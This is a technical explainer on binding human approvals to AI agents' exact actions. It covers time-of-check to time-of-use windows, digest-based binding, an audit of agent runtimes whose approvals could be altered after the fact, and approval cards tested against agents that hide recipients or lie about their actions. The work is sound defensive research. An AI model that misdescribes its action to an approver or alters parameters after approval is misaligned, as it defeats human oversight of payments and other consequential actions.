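The developer can avoid this by generating the draft in an earlier node. LangGraph then saves the finished draft, and the node that asks for approval reads the saved copy when it restarts. *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, describes a team that wanted the work before the pause to run exactly once so that a person could verify it, and found that it would have to split each such node in two. Splitting the node may not be enough if one workflow runs inside a node of another, because LangGraph then also restarts the outer node, including any model call that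 came before the inner workflow.

Restarting a node can repeat its side effects as well as its reasoning. If the node reserved 4,800 euros in the company's accounts before it asked the manager, it would reserve the money again when it resumed. LangChain advises developers to place such effects after the interrupt, or to write them so that repeating them changes nothing. It also advises them to reread outside facts such as prices and policies after a long pause, before the agent changes anything.

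According to its manual, CloudWeGo's agent framework *Eino* also reruns an interrupted node on resumption, as LangGraph does, and replaces the node's original input with an empty value unless the developer saved it. A model that drafts from an empty input is even less likely to reproduce the approved payment.

### How consistent agents are

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much tool calls vary across repeated runs of the same task. Six models each attempted 19 office-style tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times per task, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so differences between runs had to come from the models. The temperature was 1.0, a common default.

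The models usually chose the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical sequences. The parameters varied more, with an average consistency of 0.69. For two calls at the same step, this score is the number of parameter values they share divided by the number of distinct values across both. Two payment calls with the same payee and amount but differently worded references share two of four distinct values and score 0.5, so an average of 0.69 does not mean that 31 per cent of the calls were different.

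Much of this variation did no harm. Parameter consistency did not predict task success, and Yagubyan attributes many of the differences to spelling, date formats and phrasing. Variation in the choice or order of tools was more serious. The success rate was 90.2 per cent where the tool sequence was most stable and 61.2 per cent where it was least stable. Parameters were also less consistent for vague tasks (0.52) than for clear ones (0.72), so a more precise instruction from the manager would probably help.

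These models date from 2024 and 2025. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, the most recent being GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. One of their measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at the same task. The score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

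On the airline tasks, Princeton gives GPT-5.5 an average of 0.829 on this measure and 0.815 for taking its actions in the same order. The model did worse on general research tasks that involve browsing and working with files. Princeton's *Agent*, an overview page for the model, gives a combined consistency score of 0.84 for the airline tasks and 0.61 for the research tasks. This score also counts variation in cost. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that consistency remains low even in models that have become much more accurate. In the airline tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of rule violation for every model, which is discouraging for a company that wants an agent to change payments.

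An agent's average success rate can stay the same across runs even if it fails at different tasks each time. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) ran its full set of tasks three times, and GPT-5.4's overall success rate varied with a standard deviation of only 1.21 percentage points. That stability gives the manager little assurance that this particular payment will match the approved one.

### What a stored call prevents

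If the program saves the approved call and runs it unchanged at 10:40, the model has no turn in which to rewrite it. The 10:20 message may still mislead the model, the search may still find a corrected invoice, and the model might now word the reference differently, but none of this can change the saved call's parameters. This protection depends on the program running the saved call, which is what tying an approval to one exact action is meant to ensure.

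The approval covers only the calls that existed when the manager gave it. After the payment, its result enters the context and the model chooses the next step. If the manager approved a plan to settle the week's invoices, the model has yet to write the call for INV-204, and will do so after reading everything that has arrived since 10:00, including the hostile message. Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted material can keep the steps from changing, though the model may still have to fill in values it did not know at the start.

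A stored call does not protect against edits to record V-17 either, including edits by another run of the same agent. If the stored call fails and the model writes a replacement, the replacement needs its own approval.

### How small differences add up over a plan

Suppose the plan has 20 steps and the model writes each call anew after the manager approves it. Suppose also that each call matches what the manager approved with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others. Both numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the tests above. The probability that the whole plan matches is

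0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If each step independently has a 98 per cent chance of matching the approved plan, about one 20-step plan in three would contain at least one departure. With 50 steps, only about 36 per cent of plans would match completely. For 95 per cent of 20-step plans to match completely, each step would have to match about 99.7 per cent of the time.

The steps in a real plan are unlikely to be independent. An agent that misreads an invoice early may carry the mistake through every later payment, so departures may be concentrated in fewer plans and do more damage there. The injection results show a similar pattern. If each attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38 per cent of the time. The reported figure is 20 per cent, probably because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others.

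The calculation does not require independence if 0.98 is the probability that a step matches given that all the earlier ones did. Multiplying the 20 probabilities then gives 0.67 whatever happens after the first departure. The calculation still assumes that this probability is the same at every step, which may well be wrong. In Yagubyan's tests, 60 per cent of first departures came in the first two steps, though this is partly because his tasks were short, typically two or three calls.

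Not every departure matters, either. If only one in ten were serious, the risk of a serious departure would be 0.2 per cent at each step, and about 4 per cent of 20-step plans would contain one. The company can also reduce the number of steps the model rewrites. If the manager approves five of the 20 calls in their final form and the program executes them as stored, the model rewrites only 15, and the probability that the whole plan matches rises from 0.67 to 0.74.

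## The time window between approval and execution

The facts behind the payment to V-17 can change at any time between the snapshot at 09:50 and the commit at 10:40, even while the agent is idle. The likelihood of a change depends partly on the length of this window, which in this example is mostly waiting time.

### The parts of the window

The fifty minutes might break down like this:

| Part | Time | What happens |
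|---|---|---|
| Preparing the proposal | 09:50 to 09:51 | The agent reads record V-17 and writes the tool call |
| Waiting for the person | 09:51 to 10:00 | The request sits on the manager's screen |
| Queueing | 10:00 to 10:38 | The approved run waits to resume |
| Model reasoning | 10:38 to 10:39 | The model takes a turn before the payment goes out |
| The tool's own delay | 10:39 to 10:40 | The payment software processes the call |

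Waiting and queueing take up 47 of the 50 minutes. Running the stored call without another model turn saves only a minute.

People are also slower than the model and its tools in real use. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 4,300 logged sessions in which 43 developers worked with Claude Code or Codex. The median model turn took 5.7 seconds and the median tool call 0.3 seconds. The median pause before a person's next message was 1.4 minutes, but one pause in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes and one in a hundred more than 13.9 hours. These pauses fell between requests, when the developer was reading, thinking or away, so they are only a rough guide to how long an approval request would wait.

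The time spent waiting for approval is harder to isolate. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues compared the total time of each tool call with the time the tool spent running. The difference, which can include waiting for permission, had a median of 0.13 seconds and exceeded ten seconds in about 1% of calls. The researchers suspect that approvals explain some of the long delays. Most of these calls evidently did not wait for a person. When approval is needed, a developer watching the session will probably respond sooner than a manager who gets the request between meetings.

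Queueing depends on how a company runs its agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) includes 20 detailed case studies. Only five of the systems had to respond in real time, seven involved human review with relaxed timing, and some collected requests and ran them hourly or overnight. If the accounts department released approved payments at 22:00, the window for V-17 would grow from fifty minutes to more than twelve hours, even if the manager answered promptly.

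The model and its tools split the remaining time differently depending on the work. In the benchmarks of *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model took 71 to 98 per cent of the running time. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), where the agents spent much of their time running code, tools took 54 to 73 per cent. The worst delays can also be much longer than the typical one. On web-browsing tasks in *SPORK* (2026), the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. A payment service that usually responds at once could similarly hang for a minute, and a colleague could edit the supplier record in that time.

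### Why the window opens at the snapshot

The time window should start at the time of the records the agent used to prepare its proposal. Suppose the agent uses records from 09:50, a manager approves the proposal at 10:00, and the payment software executes it at 10:40. The window is then fifty minutes, ten more than if it started at approval. If a colleague changes the bank account at 09:55 and the software compares the current record only with the 10:00 version, it will find no difference and send the money to an account the manager never considered. A comparison with the 09:50 version would catch the change.

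Measuring the window from the approval click can hide most of it. If the manager had been out and approved the payment at 12:50, and the payment had followed two minutes later, a log that started at the click would show a two-minute delay, even though the supplier record behind the proposal would be three hours old.

The window can also start at different times for different facts. If the agent read the invoice at 09:40 and the supplier record at 09:50, somebody had sixty minutes to change the invoice. In a long task, the agent may rely on something it read many steps earlier, so it is safest to measure the window from the oldest reading the proposal depends on.

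The window ends when the company can no longer stop the payment, which may be after the agent issues the tool call. If the payment software holds transfers until 17:00 and can cancel them until then, the company has until 17:00 to check again.

### The chance of an innocent change

Suppose that relevant facts change at random, at an average rate λ (lambda), and that nobody is timing the changes. Over a window of length w, the probability of at least one change is

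P = 1 − exp(−λw)

where exp(−λw) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −λw. The formula comes from dividing the window into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about λw/n of containing a change, so the chance that all n slices pass without one is (1 − λw/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λw).

If the relevant facts change once in eight hours on average, the probability of a change is about 9.9 per cent over 50 minutes and 0.4 per cent over two minutes. Measuring the window from the click would lower the estimate for the V-17 payment to 8.0 per cent. The error would be much larger for the manager who answered at 12:50, with an estimate of 0.4 per cent instead of about 32 per cent.

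How often the relevant facts change matters as much as the length of the window. A budget that several departments draw on might change once in eight hours. A supplier that changes its bank once a year has about a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given fifty minutes. A company with thousands of payments will occasionally see this happen by chance, but it is still worth calling the supplier when an account changes between proposal and payment.

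*Approved Too Late* (2026) studies software that adjusts itself as it runs, with a check that approves or rejects each proposed adjustment. After the same delay, 5.3 per cent of verdicts had changed in one test environment and 48.4 per cent in another. In the formula, λ would have to differ by a factor of about twelve to produce that spread. A company therefore can't copy a safe window length from somebody else and would do better to base its own on how often its records change.

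The rate also varies over the day. For a payment that waits until 22:00, the formula gives 78 per cent, which is too high if everyone who edits the records stops work at 18:00.

### When someone chooses the moment

The formula fails when a person chooses the moment of the change. If someone wants to divert the payment, knows it is pending and can edit record V-17, they need only one edit during the fifty minutes. The probability of a change in the window is then close to one, however rarely the record changed in the past. Cutting the window to two minutes may help little if the person knows when those two minutes fall, as they would with a batch that always runs at the same time.

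A short window does make things harder for someone who has to guess. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, work this out for agents that use a browser. Suppose the agent's last check is equally likely to come at any moment in a period of length L, and the action follows after a gap of length g. A person who must fix the time of the change in advance can hit the gap with a probability of at most

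g / L

as long as g is shorter than L. If the gap is as long as the period or longer, the person can be certain of hitting it. For a two-minute gap somewhere in an eight-hour day, the limit is about 0.4 per cent, which happens to be the figure for innocent changes. But the protection comes entirely from the person's ignorance, and it disappears if, say, a notification tells them when the gap opens.

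Bishop and Dilger's second condition for an attack is that an untrusted person must be able to change the facts. This condition is therefore more useful here than any estimate of probability. If two people must confirm every change to a supplier's bank account, one dishonest colleague cannot exploit the window, however long it lasts.

### Gaps between an agent's own steps

Experiments on these gaps are scarce. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) sorted 39 papers by main subject and put only two under time-of-check to time-of-use.

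Lilienthal and Hong built a test set called TOCTOU-Bench from their 66 tasks, 56 of which they had labelled vulnerable. They used it to test three defences on an agent running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They studied the agent's own checks, with no person approving anything.

Fusing two tool calls into one lets an agent read and act without a model turn in between. In a simulated workspace on Slack, an office chat program, this cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, so the model turn accounted for nearly all of the original gap.

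The shorter gap offers less protection than it appears to, because in the logs that Lilienthal and Hong reproduce, the model had already written its message from an earlier reading when the software swapped in the fused tool. Reading again just before sending helps only if the tool compares the new reading with the old one. Otherwise, the message is still based on information from before the model started reasoning.

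Fusing also depends on knowing which calls to fuse, and automatic detection was weak. GPT-4o read the tools' descriptions and marked pairs that could form a risky sequence, and a monitor checked for those pairs. The monitor caught 25 per cent of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference sequences and 14 per cent in the sequences the agent planned itself. Lilienthal and Hong attribute these low rates to the monitor's reliance on tool descriptions alone, whereas their hand labelling also considered the user's request and the plan.

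The remaining defence rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It lowered the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, probably because most of the requests were too specific to leave the agent much choice of tools.

With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent. If each of the 66 tasks ran once, that means about five vulnerable runs instead of eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 12 per cent also seems inconsistent with the 55 vulnerable plans, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures. The timing result is more convincing, but it covers only gaps of a second or two. Fusing removes the model's thinking time but does not address the nine minutes spent waiting for the manager's answer.

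### Web pages that change before the click

Jiang and colleagues studied the gap within a single step of a browser agent. The agent captures the page as text or a screenshot, the model decides what to click, and software then clicks on the live page. They start the window at the capture because the model bases its decision on that version of the page, just as the manager based his or her decision on the 09:50 records. They put the model's reasoning time at 5 to 15 seconds per step.

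The experiment used nine pages built to change on a fixed schedule after the agent has looked at them, and five tests on real websites. In some tests the layout shifts or an advertisement covers a button. In others a value changes or a login code expires. In one example, a user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500, the price rises to $700 while the model is computing its next action, and the agent buys the ticket anyway.

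All ten open-source agents failed every test in which a value changed or something expired. Three withstood the layout changes because they select an element of the page, whereas the other seven click on a position on the screen. Selecting the element works like Bishop and Dilger's file descriptor, but it doesn't help when the button stays the same and the price beside it changes. Some failures were minor, and on two of the real websites, failing meant reporting a share or Bitcoin price that was slightly out of date.

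Gaps of several seconds also occur outside the browser. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found that the gap between screenshot and click averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu also cites a range of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds for agents on Android phones.

Jiang and colleagues propose a defence that records changes to the page's content and layout while the model is generating its next action. Immediately before the click, the software checks the record, and if the page has changed, it cancels the click and alerts the user. They added this defence to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 tests ten times. Page changes no longer misled the agent in any of the tests, whereas they had misled it in all 14 without the defence. A warning in the prompt made no difference, which is unsurprising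 because the model receives no information about what happens after the capture.

The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem than this delay, since advertisements and other moving parts change many pages constantly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often a harmless change stopped an action.

A last check also catches only changes in what it examines. Xu's version rechecks the screen just before the click, which adds less than 0.1 seconds. In trials with Claude, it stopped the click in all 180 cases where the change was visible or opened a new window. In another 45 trials, the page looked the same but would have sent the form to a different destination. The check stopped only one of those, because of an unrelated flicker in the browser.

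Jiang and colleagues' software leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click, even when the check examines the right facts. They ran two series of 1,000 trials in which a page tried to change within that gap, and it succeeded twice in one series and three times in the other. Their formula gave an upper limit of 2.6 per cent, because the check came at some point within a range of about five seconds, but they note that real delays do not follow this simple model. Two or three successes in a thousand is a low rate for one agent on one page, but a hostile page that many agents visit would get many attempts.

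### Shortening the gap and closing it

Fused tools and last-moment checks shorten the gap between the check and the action but don't close it, because the two are still separate operations and something can happen between them. An operation is atomic if nothing else can happen between its parts. When the check and the action form one atomic operation, they either happen together or the action doesn't happen.

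Browsers don't offer outside programs such an operation. A page keeps running its own scripts, and an agent has no standard way to pause it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept a click with a condition attached, such as the button's identity and position, and refuse the click if the condition no longer holds.

Payment software that holds the supplier records itself could do this with an ordinary database. The agent's program would send a single request to pay V-17 only if its bank account is still the one recorded at 09:50. The software briefly locks the record, compares the accounts, commits the payment if they match, and releases the record. A colleague's edit to the account then takes effect either before the comparison, in which case the software refuses to pay, or after the payment. Locking the record from 09:50 to 10:40 would also work, but nobody could correct it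 in the meantime, and the lock would last for hours if the manager was out.

For innocent changes, a very short gap is nearly as good as none. If one change occurs every eight hours, a gap of 0.13 seconds would let a change through about once in 220,000 payments. Atomicity matters more against someone who can time a change, because it leaves no gap to exploit. But an atomic check covers only facts that the software can read in the same step, so authority is harder to check this way if the manager's consent is stored in another system. The condition also has to name the right facts. *Beyond Approved Actions* gives an example in which somebody blocks a vendor after a payment to it has been approved. A condition that mentioned only the bank account would let that payment through.

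With an atomic check, the colleague can still edit the account at 10:15, but the payment is refused instead of misdirected. The check does not shorten the window, and each refused payment goes back to the manager for a second decision, so it is still worth shortening the window or capping it with an expiry time. At one change in eight hours, about one payment in ten would be refused after a fifty-minute window, compared with one in 240 after two minutes.

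## Tying an approval to one exact action

An atomic check on record V-17 protects the facts behind the payment, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending a different payment. At 10:40 the agent might request 4,650 euros instead of 4,800, and software that has recorded only "approved" has no basis for rejecting the call. Binding links the manager's approval to a single call, so the approval can release only that call.

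### From the call to a digest

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a complete version of binding, which works in five steps:

1. Software outside the model rewrites the call in one standard form.
2. It computes a digest of that form.
3. It generates a summary from the same form and shows it to the person.
4. It records the person's answer together with the digest.
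5. When the run resumes, it executes the call it stored. If the agent submits a call of its own, the software computes a new digest and refuses the call unless the two digests match.

The standard form is necessary because an agent can write the same payment in many ways. Putting the invoice number before the amount or adding a space would change the text without changing the payment. Kodathala and colleagues use a published standard for JSON, a common format for structured data, that fixes the field order, spacing and number format. Their software also writes file paths in full and email addresses in lower case. It leaves out the agent's explanation of the call, which doesn't affect what the call does.

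The digest comes from SHA-256, a function that turns text of any length into a number of 256 bits. The same text always gives the same digest. For two different texts, the chance of an accidental match is about one in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly one in 10⁷⁷. If Δ is the standard form of the approved call and Δ′ that of the call about to run, the software allows the call only if

SHA-256(Δ′) = SHA-256(Δ)

A program that has both calls could compare them directly. Digests are more useful when the approval and the call are in different places, because a phone can sign a digest, or a log can store one, without a copy of the whole call.

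The digest protects only what the form contains. *SUDP* (2026), a protocol that lets agents use passwords and keys without seeing them, therefore requires the form to include every field that can affect the authority being used. In an example from UT Austin's *Authorization Boundaries* lecture slides, an agent publishes a make-up quiz. The teacher approves the quiz number, the student, the opening and closing times, and a digest of the questions, so nobody can swap the questions under the same quiz number.

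### One changed digit

The payment call names supplier V-17 but no bank account. For the digest to protect the account number, the software has to look it up at 09:50 and add it to the form, which might then look like this, with the account shortened to its last four digits:

`{"account":"4471","amount_cents":480000,"currency":"EUR","invoice":"INV-203","supplier":"V-17","tool":"pay"}`

Suppose the digest of this form begins with 8f3a. At 10:40 the agent submits the same call with an account number ending in 4477. Only one digit is different, but the new digest looks nothing like the old one and begins with, say, c01e. The software refuses the call. If the new payment is correct, the manager has to approve it separately.

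An amount of 4,650 euros or a reference to INV-230 would cause the same refusal. So would the reworded "Invoice INV-203", unless the form keeps only the invoice number. The designer of the form decides which differences count, and any difference that counts changes the digest.

If the software executes the stored call, the agent cannot substitute a different one. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, saves the tool's name, its parameters and the records they refer to, and resumes from that copy after approval. The agent can work on other tasks while it waits for approval.

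### Amount and payee in European payment law

European payment law already has a rule of this kind, called dynamic linking, in Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389. It covers electronic payments made remotely, such as through online banking. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. The code the bank accepts must match the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to. If either changes, the code is no longer valid.

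The regulation does not prescribe a technology for the code. Its recitals, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed that the payer's device does not have to compute the code.

For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. Someone who submitted a question to the EBA was concerned that a batch file might contain thousands of account numbers. The rule, at least as worded, would also miss some changes. If the manager approved a batch for the week's invoices and two suppliers' amounts were then swapped, the total and the list of payees would stay the same. A digest of the whole batch would detect the swap.

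Dynamic linking also ignores the reference text and the payment date. That may be acceptable for a bank transfer, where the amount and payee matter most. But many agent actions have no amount or payee, and changing an email's attachment or a command's folder can do as much harm as changing a payee. Designs for agents therefore usually bind all the parameters. The European rules are under revision. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that in April member states' ambassadors approved a package that includes new provisions on strong authentication.

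### An audit of ten agent runtimes

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues published an audit of ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's loop and pauses it for approval. They tested nine with a stand-in for the model, so that the results would not depend on a particular model's behavior, and reviewed the tenth, OpenClaw, from its released code. Two runtimes had two approval mechanisms each, which gave twelve rows of results, and they could measure binding in eight of those rows.

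Each mechanism was rated on who could change the action after approval. It failed if someone able to resume the run could change the action, was partial if only someone able to edit the run's saved state could, and passed if neither could. Changes by the approver did not count against it.

| Mechanism | Result | What runs after approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | The call the person approved, if its parameters still match |
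| AutoGen, approval of code | Pass | Exactly the code the person approved |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP), Python version | Pass | The call with the parameters kept on the server |
| Google ADK | Partial | The approved call, unless someone edits the stored session |
| LangGraph | Fail | The parameters in the saved state when the run resumes |
| Agno | Fail | The parameters in the saved state when the run resumes |
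| Pydantic AI | Fail | The parameters in a message history supplied on resumption |
| CrewAI, check before a tool call | Fail (low severity) | The parameters as a later check leaves them |

The three that passed use different methods. OpenAI's toolkit links each call's identifier to one standard version of its parameters and rejects a resumed run if the parameters no longer match that version. AutoGen, a framework for building agents, runs the same code it showed for approval. In MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, the server that asks for approval keeps the parameters while it waits, so the answer contains nothing that could replace them.

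The four mechanisms that failed attached the approval to a point in the run, and when the run resumed, the software executed whatever it found there. Storing the approved parameters where the agent can't change them, or checking the parameters against a digest of the approved ones before execution, would prevent this in all four.

Upgrading may not fix the problem. An earlier public report listed it in Agno for versions up to 3.0.9, but Kodathala and colleagues found it again in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the latest release they tested. Binding an approval to an exact action also doesn't ensure that the approval works only once. Five of the rows allowed a second use after a rollback of the run's state.

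The audit's eight rows are too few to show how common weak binding is. The researchers also wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor but did not run them. The audit measured each runtime's default behavior, so a team that resumes runs only from a service it trusts could close some of these gaps itself. Still, the audit gives a developer who adds only the standard approval step good reason to check what that step ties the approval to.

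### Two designs that bind the whole call

Kodathala and colleagues built their own gateway, Agent Step-Up (ASU), as a reference for the tests. It runs on a separate machine, and every consequential call must go through it.

For the supplier payment, the agent would send its call to the gateway at 09:50. The gateway writes the call in the standard form, computes the digest, stores both and gives the agent only a reference number. It sends the approval page directly to the manager's phone. If the manager approves, a passkey (a cryptographic key held on the phone) signs a value computed from the digest, the reference number and a single-use random number. At 10:40 the agent sends the reference number, and the gateway executes the stored call. If the agent also sends parameters whose digest differs from the stored one, the gateway reports a mismatch and executes nothing.

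Unlike a stored "yes", the signature lets anyone with the manager's public key check later which digest the phone signed, and someone who edits the company's records can't produce a matching signature. By the researchers' reading, none of the ten runtimes leaves a record that an outsider could verify this way.

ASU also gives each tool a fixed list of typed parameters, and the gateway rejects any parameter not on the list. A call can hold only one amount and one currency, so it is clear which figure the manager approved.

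In the scripted tests, changing the parameters after approval always worked when the approval named only the run or session, and never worked against ASU. Kodathala and colleagues call this result expected, because binding makes success impossible rather than less likely. The gateway added little delay, taking a median of 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval, while the manager took nine minutes to answer.

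The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. It confirmed that the gateway executes only what the person approved, under three assumptions: the person decides from the generated summary, only the phone's owner can register its passkey, and the approval page shows the summary that belongs to the value being signed. When the researchers dropped any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. The assumption about the page matters in practice because the phone signs the value without displaying it, so the manager has to trust what the page shows.

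The phone itself made no measurable difference. A summary generated by trusted software on the agent's own machine gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the researchers attribute the other three to a feature unrelated to the phone. The test design partly explains this, because the tests never tampered with that machine's display. The argument for a separate phone is that it still works if someone takes over the agent's machine, and that it makes the signed record possible.

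Microsoft's action-bound approval design has much in common with ASU. It is part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that, according to Microsoft (2026), enforces policies on agents while they run. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the design computes a digest over the whole action, uses up the approval at execution and blocks the action if any check fails. Text from a language model cannot count as a human approval. In their tests, changing a parameter or adding a field produced a different digest, and the software blocked the call. They rate it the strongest of the designs by others that they tested.

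One defect they found shows how a small formatting difference can change a digest. Microsoft's software writes decimal numbers in Python's style instead of the JSON standard's, so three of five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in a checking program written in another language. This error can block a valid payment but not release a wrong one. Using whole cents avoids it, which is why the form above has 480000 and not 4800.00. Unlike ASU, Microsoft's design does not have the approver sign the digest, and it lets the surrounding software determine where the approver answers.

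Both designs differ from a gateway that applies a fixed policy to every call. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes such a gateway, with a sample policy that caps a transaction at 5,000 dollars. A similar cap in euros would allow both the approved 4,800 euros and the unapproved 4,650, because it limits what the agent may do in general without checking what the manager agreed to this time. Uchibeke's specification includes passing a call to a person, but the software doesn't do this yet.

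### What the approver reads

A manager can't read a digest, so they approve a description of the action instead. If the description is wrong, the system can execute exactly the action bound to the approval and still do something the manager never meant to approve. The MCP software had this problem even though it passed the audit for binding. In another of the researchers' tests, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical approval requests because the server's message omitted the details. Google's Agent Payments Protocol had a milder version of the problem. It ties the approval to the payee's identifier, but its sample screen displays a name that the merchant chooses, so two payees can look the same.

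The remedy is to generate the description from the call. ASU's summary, called a card, lists every recipient in its title and every parameter below. It marks unusual characters, separates parameter names chosen by the agent from the card's own labels, and puts the agent's explanation in a box labelled as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect using 15 language models as automated approvers. Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them, once from the agent's description and once from the card. In one case, the user wanted a report emailed to a manager, but the agent's call also sent a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the call when they read the agent's description, which left out the copy, and refused it when they read the card.

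Across all the harmful requests, the catch rate rose from 0.30 with the agent's description to 0.98 with the card, and every model improved. The card's lowest catch rate, 0.88, was for requests in which a plausible value had replaced the right one. An approver who sees a bank account number with one altered digit, for example, may have no reason to doubt it.

The improvement came with false alarms. The models refused 16 per cent of the harmless requests when they read the card, and none when they read the agent's description. Most of these refusals occurred because the card displayed placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real message bodies. Of the 103 refusals, 88 mentioned the placeholder, and without them the rate would have been about 2 per cent. The placeholder doesn't fully account for the improvement, because the catch rate would still be 0.92 even if every refusal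 of a harmful request that mentioned it counted as a miss.

The researchers tested no people, so the figures apply to arrangements like Claude Code's automatic reviewer and not to the manager. Their simulations of human approvers suggest that how much the card helps depends on how attentive the approver is. When the agent lied about its action, an approver programmed to compare the card with the task let through 3 per cent of attacks, compared with 54 per cent when it saw the agent's description instead. An approver programmed to believe the agent's explanation let through 54 per cent either way. Removing the explanation from the card cut this to 5 per cent, which is a reason to leave it out when people decide. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a visibly dangerous command, so there is little reason for optimism about how closely people will read the card.

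A summary can also be accurate but too short. In another simulation, 20 per cent of attacks got through when the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6 per cent with the full card. The software bound every parameter in both cases, but the approver couldn't object to a change the card didn't show.

### Shell commands and web forms

This method suits payments because the person approving them already understands their fields. It is harder to apply to coding agents. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes a program between the agent and the computer that works out what a command would do, shows this to the user, and binds the approval to a digest of the command. The idea comes from a long-standing principle in digital signatures that people should see exactly what they sign.

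Weng's prototype refused all three calls that were swapped after approval, which shows only that the comparison works. Explaining commands was much harder. On 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix tools, the prototype raised a warning for 90 per cent. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87 per cent as impossible to inspect. Both figures depend on a list of tools that the prototype trusts. A longer list would reduce needless prompts but miss more misuse. Weng concludes that a program that only examines commands before they run cannot avoid this trade-off.

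The prototype also assumes that every command passes through it and that the agent can't tamper with the approval screen, but it doesn't ensure either. If either assumption is false, a correct digest offers little protection.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to browser agents and also provides the approval screen. Its software reads the destination, recipient, amount and any attachment from the web form, not from the label on the button. It shows them in the browser's own window, where the page can't alter them, and makes "Deny" the most prominent choice. When the form is submitted, the software compares the recipient and amount in the outgoing request with the approved ones. If either differs, it stops the request and asks for approval again. Because it checks the values leaving the browser, it would catch changes made in the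 short gap that Jiang and colleagues measured between the last look at the page and the click.

The comparison is looser than a digest of the whole call. It ignores spacing and capitalization in the recipient's name, and a call with a reworded payment reference would still pass. This avoids needless refusals but also lets through changes to any field outside the comparison.

In 293 trials with five models, attacks succeeded 78 per cent of the time without an approval step and 72 per cent with a confirmation based on the page's own labels. With the card, none succeeded, and the agents completed 78 per cent of legitimate tasks, compared with 80 per cent before. This result provides little evidence of how people would respond to the card, because the simulated approver refused every action that the card marked as high risk. The trials also provide little evidence on binding, since only one of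 the 24 scenarios changed the payee after approval.

### The same call with a different effect

A matching digest shows only that the call is unchanged. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) compares how much existing designs cover. Some bind the approval to the command, while others bind it to a few recorded fields, to the command's later effects, or to all the code that a module depends on. If something outside that coverage changes, the digest stays the same.

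*Beyond Approved Actions* puts the intended result into the standard form instead. In its software, EffectMatch, the approver confirms which records may change, how, and what must stay the same. For a cancelled order, that includes the eligible items and the refund, which the software works out from the order's current state and the company's rules. The approver sees more of the consequences, but someone has to write those rules for each kind of task.

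A form that names only V-17 would not catch the colleague's edit at 10:15. If the form also includes the account number, the stored call pays the account the manager approved, even if the supplier really has changed banks and closed that account.

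## Approving a plan within stated limits

The manager can tie an approval to the payment of INV-203 because the call exists by 10:00. But when the manager reads a plan to settle the week's invoices, the agent hasn't yet opened INV-204, so there is no amount to put in the standard form and no digest to compute. The company could ask for a new approval at each invoice, but people who see many prompts tend to approve nearly all of them. Alternatively, the manager can approve a range of payments in advance, and software can refuse any payment outside it.

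### A set of permitted payments

A bounded approval is a set of permitted actions, described by limits that a program can check. An exact approval is the special case in which the set has one member. Suppose the plan covers INV-203 from V-17 for 4,800 euros, INV-204 from V-22 and INV-205 from V-31, and the manager expects the last two to come to about 3,100 and 2,900 euros. At 10:00 the manager approves payments within these limits:

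- only to V-17, V-22 or V-31
- at most 5,000 euros to each supplier
- at most 12,000 euros in total
- today only

Let s be the supplier and m the amount of the next payment. Let P(s) be what the agent has already paid that supplier under this approval, and P what it has paid altogether. The software releases the payment, if it is still the same day, only when

s ∈ {V-17, V-22, V-31} and P(s) + m ≤ 5,000 and P + m ≤ 12,000

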